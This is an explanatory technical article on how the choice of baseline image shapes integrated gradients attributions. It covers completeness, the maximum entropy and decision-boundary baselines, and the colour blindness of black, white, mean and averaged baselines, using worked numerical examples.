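# Choosing baseline images for attribution methods: neutral, on-manifold and randomly sampled baselines

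## What a baseline image does in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) explains an image classifier's output on a single picture. It compares the picture with a second image, the baseline, and divides the difference between the classifier's two outputs among the pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still describe it as the most widely used method that integrates gradients along a path. The user must choose the baseline, which is commonly a black image. A blurred copy of the picture, random noise or another photograph would be equally valid mathematically, and each can lead to a different account of which pixels mattered.

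### Scores, gradients and saliency maps

An image reaches a classifier as a long list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue intensity at each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers in all. The classifier is a function that turns this list into one raw score, or logit, for every class. Networks built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, typically have 1,000 classes. A last step, the softmax, converts the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

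$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}.$$

It matters whether one explains a class's logit or its probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred logits when searching for images that maximise a class, because a class's probability can rise when only the other classes' scores fall. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for an output between 0 and 1, which fits a probability, but many later papers apply it to logits. The formulas below are the same for both, and $F$ stands for whichever output the user picks.

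The gradient of $F$ at pixel $i$, written $\partial F/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the output changes when only that pixel's value changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute gradient among each pixel's three colour channels and displayed the results as a saliency map. They started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, with the gradients as weights. Textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teach saliency maps in this form, although the term now also covers pictures of attributions.

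Unlike a gradient, an attribution is in the units of the output. It is a signed number that gives a pixel's share of the change in output between baseline and input. Drawing attributions as a map loses much of that information. For its maps, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) adds up the three channels of each pixel, takes the absolute value, and caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colour scale. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign in one of their examples, a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Attributions were positive on the rim of each lesion and negative in its interior, a difference that absolute values would have hidden. They inferred from this difference that the network relies on the boundary of the lesion.

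### The formula

Gradients taken at the image itself have a well-known defect, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrated with a network of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ equals $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Below $x = 1$ this function is simply $x$, and from there on it is flat at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0. A gradient map would therefore give the input no importance, even though moving it from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1. Image classifiers flatten in a similar way (saturation).

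The remedy is to collect gradients over the whole route from the baseline to the input. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

The path consists of the intermediate images $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The image is the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ and the input at $\alpha = 1$, and in between it mixes the two pixel by pixel. If the baseline is black, the intermediate images are darker versions of the input. If the baseline is another photograph, they form a cross-fade from that photograph to the input.

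The integral is the average gradient of the output with respect to pixel $i$ along this path. Multiplying it by the pixel difference $x_i - x'_i$ gives the pixel's attribution. A pixel with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore has zero attribution, however large its gradients are.

Applied to the one-variable function at $x = 2$, the formula gives an answer that depends on the starting point.

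| Baseline $x'$ | $f(x')$ | Difference $x - x'$ | Average gradient | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the function rises over the first half of the path and is flat over the second, so the average gradient is one half and the attribution is 1. With a baseline of 1.5, the function is flat along the whole path, so the attribution is 0, the same as the local gradient. Both results are correct. The output at 1.5 is already 1, so there is no change to explain. But a user who wanted to know whether $x$ matters to this function would draw opposite conclusions from the two rows.

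### Completeness, and why it cannot pick a baseline

In each row of the table, the attribution equals $f(2) - f(x')$. This is an instance of a general property, completeness: the attributions of all pixels add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To derive it, write $u(\alpha)$ for the output at the intermediate image $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. The chain rule gives the slope of $u$, and the fundamental theorem of calculus turns the accumulated slope into a difference between the two ends of the path:

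$$\frac{du}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i},$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = \int_0^1 \frac{du}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = u(1) - u(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness gives an attribution its meaning as a quantity. The attribution's size is the amount the pixel contributed to the change in output, and its sign shows whether that contribution was an increase or a decrease (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*).

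Nothing in the derivation restricts the baseline $x'$. Completeness holds for a black image, for noise and for a photograph of a different object, so it is not evidence that any one of them is the right choice. Sarpong and Commey give a small example with the function $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The baseline $(0, 0)$ gives each variable an attribution of 1/2, while the baseline $(1, 0)$ gives the first variable 0 and the second 1. The attributions sum to 1 in both cases because the output is 0 at both baselines. The second variable's attribution doubles even though the variable goes from 0 to 1 both times. A pixel's attribution therefore depends on the baseline values of the other pixels too, because they determine the intermediate images at which its gradient is computed.

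Completeness requires the gradient to exist almost everywhere on the path. Networks with ReLUs have kinks, where the gradient is undefined, but the path usually crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an exception, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The two variables are equal along the whole path, so neither partial derivative exists anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

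The 2017 paper also argued that IG is the only method of its class with certain desirable properties, such as treating variables with identical roles equally. Later authors found counterexamples to parts of that argument, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved uniqueness from other sets of axioms. These results concern how to divide the change in output once the baseline is fixed. Their definition of an attribution method takes the input, baseline and model as given, so even a perfect uniqueness theorem would not determine which baseline to use.

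### Computing the integral

For a real network the integral has no convenient closed form. Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points on the path:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

With one step ($m = 1$), integrated gradients uses only the gradient at the input itself. If the baseline is black, the result is the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, which is an older attribution method that needs less computation. For the one-variable function at $x = 2$ with baseline 0, one step gives 0, five steps give 0.8 and 25 steps give 0.96, while the true value is 1.

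Completeness can be used to check whether $m$, the number of steps, is large enough. One adds up the approximate attributions, compares the total with $F(x) - F(x')$, and increases $m$ if the gap is large. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5%. How large a gap is acceptable is a matter of judgement. The Distill article suggests comparing the gap with the size of the output, and its figures use 500 steps.

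The number of steps needed depends heavily on the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) tested 1,012 images with a black baseline and reports that the completeness error was already below 1% of the output difference at eight steps, the smallest count tested. Language models can need far more. The 2017 paper used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network that it described as highly nonlinear. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 for three families of language models and 1,000 for a fourth, Qwen, which converged more slowly.

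According to a theorem in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), the completeness error of an $m$-step sum is exactly the numerical error in the path integral of the total. The check can still miss errors on individual pixels, because they can cancel in the total. For example, with $f$ as above, the correct attributions for $f(x_1) - f(x_2)$ at the input $(2, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$ are 1 and −1. A single step gives 0 and 0, but the completeness error is zero. It therefore makes sense to check also that the ranking of features has stopped changing. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* does this for the contributions of 16,384 pathways through a network. On the vast majority of images, the set of top pathways at 64 steps overlapped by more than 0.9 with the set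 at 512 steps.

A small completeness error means that the sum has converged for the baseline in use, but the error can be just as small for a badly chosen baseline as for a good one.

### What it means for a pixel to be absent

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline, despite the arbitrariness it introduces, by appealing to how people assign blame. People hold one thing responsible for an outcome by comparing what happened with what would have happened in its absence, and the baseline represents that absence. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) find the same reasoning behind 26 other explanation methods, all of which simulate removing features from a model. They trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where a circumstance is present with an otherwise similar case where it is not.

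IG applies the Aumann–Shapley method, which comes from a field where absence is easy to define. The economists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1974. It divides the cost of a joint project among its participants according to their demands. An absent participant has a demand of zero, and the project still has a definite cost. Absence is also well defined in cooperative games generally, because a player is either in a coalition or out of it and the game has a value for every coalition. The older Shapley value relies on this. It adds players one at a time and averages each player's effect over all possible orders of arrival. Sundararajan and colleagues considered using it for images but saw practical objections. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players, so even one order of arrival takes 10,000 evaluations of the network.

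A pixel can't be left out of an image the way a player can stay out of a coalition, so its absence has to be represented by some value. The machine-learning literature calls this representation missingness. The obvious candidate is zero, which for a pixel means black, a colour that real objects can have. The Distill article illustrates the problem with a model that predicts a patient's risk from measurements that include blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar reading is 0, which would be fatal, an all-zero baseline makes the difference $x_i - x'_i$ equal to 0, and blood sugar receives no share of the predicted risk.

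*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) explains that convolutional networks cannot process an image with missing pixels, because they slide filters across the picture and need a complete grid of values. A removed pixel therefore has to be replaced with some value, which becomes part of the input. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a convolutional network classified the result as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the black squares.

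Vision transformers are a partial exception. They split the image into patches and process these as a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could remove a patch entirely by dropping its token. IG cannot use this method directly, because a token is either present or absent, and IG takes gradients along a continuous path from absence to presence. It also needs such a path for every pixel, not just for whole patches.

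Users of IG therefore use an ordinary image (or, in later variants, an average over many) to represent the absence of pixels. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the black image, arguing that the network's prediction for it is neutral.

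## Judging whether a baseline is neutral

Calling the black image neutral can mean that the network's output for it favours no answer, or that the image contains nothing to recognise. An image can meet either requirement without meeting the other, because a network can produce a confident prediction for a blank image and an output that favours no answer for a detailed one.

Sundararajan and colleagues asked for both, and they advised checking that the baseline scores near zero for the class being explained. If it does, completeness means that the attributions add up to almost all of the input's score, so a user can read them as shares of that score without considering the baseline.

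To show why the score alone is not enough, they described an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to manipulate a network's prediction. Suppose the picture to explain shows an elephant. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its "elephant" score to zero, so the photograph passes the check. But using it as the baseline would put the microscope into the explanation, because the path would be a cross-fade from microscope to elephant and the pixel differences $x_i - x'_i$ would contain the outlines of both objects. An unaltered photograph of a microscope would probably do the same harm, since a competent classifier already gives it almost no elephant score.

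They therefore added that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal", so that whatever appears in the map belongs to the input. They thought both black and noise images qualified for object recognition, but leaned towards black for presentation, because it may show edges more cleanly. For text networks, they replaced every word's embedding (the vector of numbers that represents it) with zeros, although this is not a valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

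Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, objects to calling a baseline neutral without measuring it, and distinguishes baselines that are uninformative to people, uninformative relative to the dataset, and uninformative to the model. Black and random images belong to the first group, and the average training image belongs to the second. Neither kind guarantees anything about the model's output. For example, if a network's task is to tell black images from white ones, a black baseline is the clearest possible evidence for one of the answers.

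Recent papers still use "neutral" in different senses. According to *Counterfactual Training* (2026), a baseline should produce a neutral prediction, but it uses random noise, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, for all datasets. Noise looks uninformative to a person, but the network's prediction for it may not be neutral. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses a recording of the heart at rest, because rest is a neutral physiological state. Such a recording contains a lot of signal, and a network might classify it with high confidence, but it suits a user who wants to know what has changed since the patient was at rest.

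### Three standards for an uninformative output

Suppose a classifier has three classes, which make up 70%, 20% and 10% of its training data, and gives an image a probability of 0.95 for class 1. The table compares three baselines. One has a near-zero score for class 1, one has equal probabilities for all classes, and one has probabilities that match the class frequencies. The last column gives the entropy of each prediction,

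$$H(P) = -\sum_c P_c \log P_c,$$

which is 0 for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally probable.

| Standard | Prediction at the baseline | Total to explain for class 1 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-zero score | (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Equal probabilities | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.62 | 1.10 |
| Class frequencies | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The near-zero baseline leaves the most to explain, but at that baseline the classifier assigns class 3 a probability of 98%. The attributions therefore explain why the classifier predicts class 1 rather than class 3, and a pixel can receive a positive attribution merely for removing evidence for class 3.

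A baseline that is not neutral can still be useful. For example, a doctor who asks what distinguishes a diseased retina from a healthy one may want a baseline that the network confidently calls healthy. With only two classes, no baseline with a near-zero probability for the class being explained is neutral, because the network confidently assigns it to the other class. With 1,000 classes, a baseline with equal probabilities gives each class 0.001, so it also passes the near-zero check. But passing the check does not imply equal probabilities, because an image that the network confidently labels a microscope passes it for the other 999 classes.

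The near-zero standard makes sense only for probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the function $F(x) = x + 1$ to show that a natural-looking baseline of 0 need not score near zero. With a baseline of 0, IG attributes $x$ to the input and leaves out the constant 1. With a baseline of −1, where the output is zero, it attributes $x + 1$, so the input also gets credit for the constant.

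If 70% of images belong to class 1 and 10% to class 3, someone who knows nothing else about a particular image should give class 1 a probability of 0.7. On this view, giving each of the three classes a probability of one third already reflects evidence about the image, even though it may look like ignorance. By Bayes' rule, moving from those frequencies to equal probabilities takes evidence that favours class 3 over class 1 by a factor of seven.

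The class-frequency baseline leaves only 0.25 to explain, the amount by which this image moved the classifier's output from the base rate. This baseline has a drawback for common classes. If the classifier gave another image a probability of 0.7 for class 1, the attributions would sum to zero, even if the image clearly showed the object. The user must also decide whose frequencies to use, since the training data may differ from the images the classifier is used on. In a dataset with the same number of images per class, the class frequencies are the same as equal probabilities.

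### The maximum entropy baseline

Tan chose equal probabilities as the target and defined the baseline as the input at which the entropy of the model's prediction is highest:

$$x' = \arg\max_x \; H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(S(x))\big),$$

where $S(x)$ is the list of logits. Gradient ascent finds it. Starting from some image, one computes the gradient of the entropy with respect to every pixel, changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The picture to explain plays no part in this, so one baseline serves for every prediction the model makes. Tan regards that independence as essential, on the grounds that a baseline that borrows from the input keeps some of the information it is supposed to lack.

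The first test used small artificial tables in which only some features determined the label. A two-layer network learned these perfectly, so the correct attributions were known to be large for the relevant features and zero for the rest. Tan ran IG with 100 steps from baselines across the whole range of valid values and measured how far the attributions were from the correct ones. The error was lowest close to where the entropy peaked.

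The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and baselines in which every pixel had the same value. The correct attributions for these images are unknown, so Tan used a weighted average of 17 attribution methods as a substitute. On 100 test images per network, the baselines whose attributions agreed best with this average clustered near the entropy peak. For two networks whose peak lay away from zero, the best baselines shifted towards the peak but did not match it exactly. Tan concludes that an all-zero baseline works for some networks because their entropy happens to peak near zero. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the tables because it shows only agreement with an average of attribution methods, one of which is IG itself.

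Tan also ran an ablation test on two MNIST networks and on a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The test replaces pixels that have positive attributions and uses entropy to measure how much information the prediction loses. The table gives the mean scores for some of the baselines and for a random map (higher is better).

| Baseline for IG | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
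|---|---|---|---|
| None (random map) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| All zeros | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The maximum entropy baseline has an advantage in this test because it also supplies the replacement pixels and the score depends on the quantity it maximises. But the version with free pixels clearly leads only on the fully connected network. It scores below the all-zeros baseline on the convolutional network and slightly below Gaussian noise on ResNet18. A random map scores 0.322 on ResNet18, not far below the 0.383 for all zeros, so small differences between ResNet18 scores mean little.

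A baseline chosen to maximise the entropy of the model's predictions can also contain signal. Gradient ascent could start from the microscope photograph and, if small changes were enough, stop at an image that still showed a microscope but for which the model gave every class equal probability.

### Many baselines give the same output

Several baselines can meet the same output standard. Suppose a two-class classifier has the logit $S = x_1 + x_2$ for the first class, so that $S = 0$ gives each class a probability of 0.5. The input $(3, -1)$ has a logit of 2. For a linear function, IG gives each feature an attribution equal to its weight times the difference between its input and baseline values. Both weights here are 1, so each attribution equals that difference.

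| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, −4) | 0 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

The model gives equal class probabilities at all three baselines, so its output has maximum entropy at each. If the classes are equally common, these probabilities also match the class frequencies. Yet $x_1$ is the main support for the prediction in the first row and counts against it in the last, while $x_2$ does the opposite. Requiring a particular output at the baseline therefore fixes the sum of the attributions, but not how that sum is divided among the features.

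Liu and colleagues make a similar point with the cubic $x^3 - 6x^2 + 11x - 6$, which is zero at 1, 2 and 3. They warn that choosing any one of these as the baseline could bias the attributions, but completeness prevents this when there is only one variable. At $x = 4$ the function equals 6, and IG attributes 6 to $x$ from each of the three baselines. The choice starts to matter when at least two features share the total.

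Requiring a particular score for one class imposes one equation on the baseline, and requiring equal probabilities for 1,000 classes imposes 999. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 degrees of freedom, and each equation typically removes one. Even with 999 equations, there are about 149,500 independent ways to change the baseline without changing the prediction. The solution that gradient ascent finds therefore depends on its starting image.

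One response is to use more than one baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) groups these methods into those that average over baselines, those that construct sets of them, and those that weight the candidates. The alternative is to keep one baseline and add a condition that determines which one to use.

### Choosing a point on the decision boundary

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its predicted class changes. With two classes, these inputs have a predicted probability of 0.5 for each class, which is also the maximum-entropy prediction. With more classes, an input on the boundary need not have maximum entropy. In the three-class example, inputs with predictions of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) both lie on the boundary between classes 1 and 2, but as baselines they leave totals of 0.45 and 0.55 to attribute.

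*A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani and colleagues, 2020) defines an output $\alpha$ as neutral if the person using the model makes one decision above it and another below it. If a bank refuses credit whenever the predicted risk of default exceeds 20%, then $\alpha$ is 0.2, even though repayment is predicted to be four times as likely as default at that threshold. The attributions then explain why an applicant fell on one side of the threshold.

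Since infinitely many inputs have the output $\alpha$, Izzo and colleagues restrict the search to what they call fair baselines. In a network with a single layer, raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output and raising one with a negative weight lowers it. A fair baseline puts every feature at an equally favourable place in its own distribution:

$$x'_j = \begin{cases} C_j^{-1}(p) & \text{if } w_j > 0, \\ C_j^{-1}(1-p) & \text{if } w_j \le 0, \end{cases}$$

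where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ and $C_j^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a fraction $p$ of the data for that feature lies. At $p = 0$ every feature takes its least favourable value and the output is as low as it can be, while at $p = 1$ it is as high as it can be. The output changes continuously in between, so it passes through $\alpha$ at some $p$. If it rises strictly, there is only one such baseline. The algorithm starts at $p = 0$ and increases $p$ in small steps until the output is close enough to $\alpha$.

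For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat every neuron as a single-layer network and work backwards from the output. This produces many baselines, which they use together. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers, so the method is impractical for large image classifiers.

They tested their neutral baseline on tabular data, using Shapley values. On 100 synthetic datasets and a set of credit-card records, it was the only baseline for which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed features. The confidence ends at zero by design, because the model outputs 0.5 when every feature is set to its neutral baseline value. In a second test, they retrained the model without the highest-ranked features and measured how much its performance dropped. The neutral baseline did best on the credit-card records, but averaging over baselines drawn from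 the dataset did better on the synthetic data.

Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, also put the baseline on the decision boundary, but they want it to lie within the data distribution and to be the boundary point closest to the input. They prefer the closest point because a path from a distant one may cross the boundary again before it reaches the input. The part of the path before that crossing adds nothing to the total attribution, because the output is 0.5 at both ends, but it can add to one feature's attribution and subtract from another's. A straight path from the closest point cannot cross the boundary again, because the crossing would be a boundary point even closer to the input.

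Informed Baseline Search looks for candidate baselines by starting from an example and checking which of two classes the network favours. It then moves towards a randomly drawn training example of the other class, by a step proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and 0.5. It repeats this with new random examples until the probability is within a set tolerance of 0.5. If the network classifies two examples from different classes correctly, the line between them must cross the decision boundary, so a suitable point exists, though the search is not guaranteed to reach it. With few training examples to aim at, the search can loop, so the algorithm includes a factor that shrinks the steps over time.

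On two datasets with two features each, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a method that computes it exactly in two dimensions. The largest test used simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels, of which 53 were informative. In Morasso and colleagues' examples, the closest boundary point gave only positive attributions, while distant or random baselines gave mixed signs. They count this in favour of their choice. They tested only synthetic data with two classes, a limit they acknowledge in part.

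The positive signs are weaker evidence than they seem, because for a linear classifier they follow from the geometry. If $S(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the closest boundary point and the resulting attributions of the logit are

$$x' = x - S(x)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = S(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

The factor $w_i^2/\|w\|^2$ is never negative, so no two features can have attributions of opposite sign. It is also the same for every input, so even two very different inputs divide their totals among the features in the same proportions. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) derive the corresponding result in *Best of both worlds* for the last layer of a two-class network, where they attribute the prediction to concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels. A concept's share there is the squared cosine of the angle between its direction and the weight vector, whatever the input.

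In the linear example above, the closest point is $(2, -2)$, which gives each feature an attribution of 1. If both features have the same distribution, the fair baseline of Izzo and colleagues is $(0, 0)$, which gives attributions of 3 and −1. So whether $x_2$ appears to have helped or hurt the prediction depends on which of these two defensible ways of choosing among neutral baselines is used. Morasso and colleagues recommend looking at the average gradient and the difference $x_i - x'_i$ separately, which recovers the direction in which each feature acts.

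Another problem is that, for photographs, the closest boundary point may be a copy of the input with an almost invisible pattern added. Adversarial examples show that such a tiny change can be enough to alter a classifier's answer. IG would then multiply the gradients by that pattern. Requiring the baseline to resemble the data does not clearly rule this out, because the altered copy still looks like a photograph. Informed Baseline Search makes it less likely by moving towards training examples, but the baselines it finds are blends of several images. In both cases the baseline retains much of the input, which Tan's definition is meant to prevent.

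## What black, grey, blurred and noise baselines hide

The most common baselines are a single colour, a blurred copy of the input and random noise, all of which a user can make without consulting the network. Black is still the usual choice. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) used it for all the path methods it compared on ImageNet, "following standard practice". Each of these baselines suppresses the attributions of certain pixels, regardless of how the network uses them. This follows from the formula for IG, so a user can predict which pixels will be affected before computing anything.

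### Colour blindness

Because IG multiplies by the pixel difference $x_i - x'_i$, a pixel that has the baseline's own value gets exactly zero, and a pixel close to that value gets little. If $G_i$ is the largest absolute gradient at pixel $i$ anywhere on the path, then

$$|\mathrm{IG}_i| \le |x_i - x'_i| \, G_i .$$

With a black baseline and intensities between 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.05 can get an attribution of at most $0.05\,G_i$. A pixel at 0.95 with the same $G_i$ can get up to 19 times as much.

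*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates the problem with a photograph of a killer whale, which the network classifies correctly. With a black baseline, the saliency map leaves out the black parts of the whale. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, found the same problem with a black beetle. The map highlighted the bright background and omitted the centre of the insect. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose black pixels almost certainly help the network recognise it but can receive no attribution.

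Completeness explains why the beetle's background lit up: if the black pixels get nothing, the other pixels share the whole change in output. A function of two pixels shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 (1 - x_2),$$

which responds to a bright pixel next to a dark one. For the input $(1, 0)$ the output is 1, and it falls to 0 if either pixel takes the other's value.

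| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of the bright pixel | Attribution of the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The function depends equally on both pixels, and its output is 0 for both the black image and the white one. A black baseline assigns all the credit to the bright pixel, while a white baseline assigns it all to the dark pixel. A mid-grey baseline divides the credit evenly, but the total is smaller because the output at that baseline is 0.25.

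A baseline's colour blindness applies to each colour channel separately. A pure red pixel has the values $(1, 0, 0)$, so only its red channel can receive an attribution with a black baseline, and only its green and blue channels can with a white one. Yellow is $(1, 1, 0)$, so a network might tell red peppers from yellow ones by their lack of green. A black baseline would then give the green channel of the pure red pixels no attribution, even though the network relies on it.

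### When a missing value should get nothing

One can reply that this is what a baseline is for, since an explanation should not credit absent features. The Distill article acknowledges that this idea is central to the definition of a baseline and that Sundararajan and colleagues knew of the effect.

Ignoring pixels that match the baseline is reasonable when the baseline's value means "nothing here" wherever it occurs. MNIST digits are white strokes on a black background, so black means no ink. A user who asks which strokes led to the prediction does not want the empty background highlighted. For other questions, though, empty space can be evidence. The blank centre of a 0 helps to distinguish it from an 8, and a black baseline cannot show that.

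In photographs, a baseline colour chosen to represent absence often fails because real objects have that colour too. Black, for example, is part of a killer whale's appearance. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) met this problem in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, with a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, and a black baseline would have given almost no credit to the lesion itself, so they used noise instead.

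Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend black on more general grounds. They argue that people describe a picture relative to an implicit black image, much as they describe a car's speed relative to the road, and that pixel values naturally start at 0. They concede that a model's outputs may not be zero for a black image. DETR, a network that locates objects, still produces boxes and class scores for an entirely black input. They therefore treat those outputs as the starting point for the explanation, which is consistent with completeness. This does not fix colour blindness, however, and the argument that pixel values start at 0 depends on how the software encodes pixels.

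### Other single colours

Changing the colour of the baseline only changes which pixels it hides. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that using any constant colour as the baseline makes that colour unimportant by definition. A white baseline would reveal the black parts of the killer whale but hide its white patches.

A mean-colour image represents absence with the average colour, a reasonable guess for an unknown pixel, rather than with an extreme such as black or white. If the average is close to mid-grey, black and white pixels both differ from it by about 0.5, so both can receive credit. Middle tones, which are common in photographs, then receive little or no credit because they are close to the baseline.

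The choice of average also matters. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which compares ways of replacing removed pixels, distinguishes the dataset's average colour, the dataset's median colour and the average colour of the particular image. The first two hide the same colour in every picture, while the image's own average hides whichever colour dominates that picture. For a small yellow bird against a large green background, the average would be close to green, so the background would get little credit even if the network relied on it. The baseline alone could therefore produce a map that picks out the bird, which a user might take as a good result.

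The choice of baseline can change results a great deal. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), IG's score on a pixel-replacement test nearly doubled when a blurred baseline replaced an all-zero one.

### Averaging a black map and a white map

Kapishnikov and colleagues combined two constant baselines. Their method, XRAI, divides an image into regions and ranks the regions by their attributions. To obtain the attributions, it runs IG once from black and once from white. Their argument for using both is that the sizes of the two pixel differences always add up to 1:

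$$|x_i - 0| + |x_i - 1| = 1 \quad \text{for every } x_i \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

They conclude that using both black and white baselines gives every pixel an equal chance of contributing, whatever its colour. With both, the map of the black beetle showed attribution for dark as well as bright pixels, and IG did better in their tests than with black alone. In the two-pixel example, averaging the black and white maps gives each pixel a sensible 0.5.

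But the argument uses absolute values, and attributions have signs. Let $g^b_i$ be the average gradient at pixel $i$ on the path from black, and $g^w_i$ the average on the path from white. The mean of the two attributions is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\, x_i \, g^b_i - (1 - x_i)\, g^w_i \,\big].$$

The second term is subtracted, even though the weights $x_i$ and $1 - x_i$ add up to 1. If the average gradient is the same on both paths, say $g_i$, the expression becomes $(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})\, g_i$. This is what IG would give from a mid-grey baseline with the same average gradient, and it is zero for a mid-grey pixel. For a linear model the two gradients are always equal, so averaging the black and white maps gives the mid-grey map but takes twice the computation.

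In a real network the two gradients usually differ, and a mid-grey pixel then gets a quarter of the difference between them as its credit. A single baseline always gives zero credit to pixels of its own colour. The average doesn't always do this to grey pixels, but it can still suppress them. It also relies on different paths for different pixels, since a black pixel gets all its credit from the path that starts at white, and a white pixel from the path that starts at black.

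### The maximum-distance image

The Distill article considers an image designed to avoid colour blindness altogether. It is the valid image farthest from the input, measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences. Since each value can be moved independently, the farthest image sets every channel of every pixel to the opposite extreme:

$$x'_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_i < \tfrac{1}{2}, \\ 0 & \text{if } x_i \ge \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

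Every pixel then differs from its baseline value by at least 0.5, whatever its colour. In the two-pixel example, the baseline is $(0, 1)$ and each pixel gets an attribution of 0.5.

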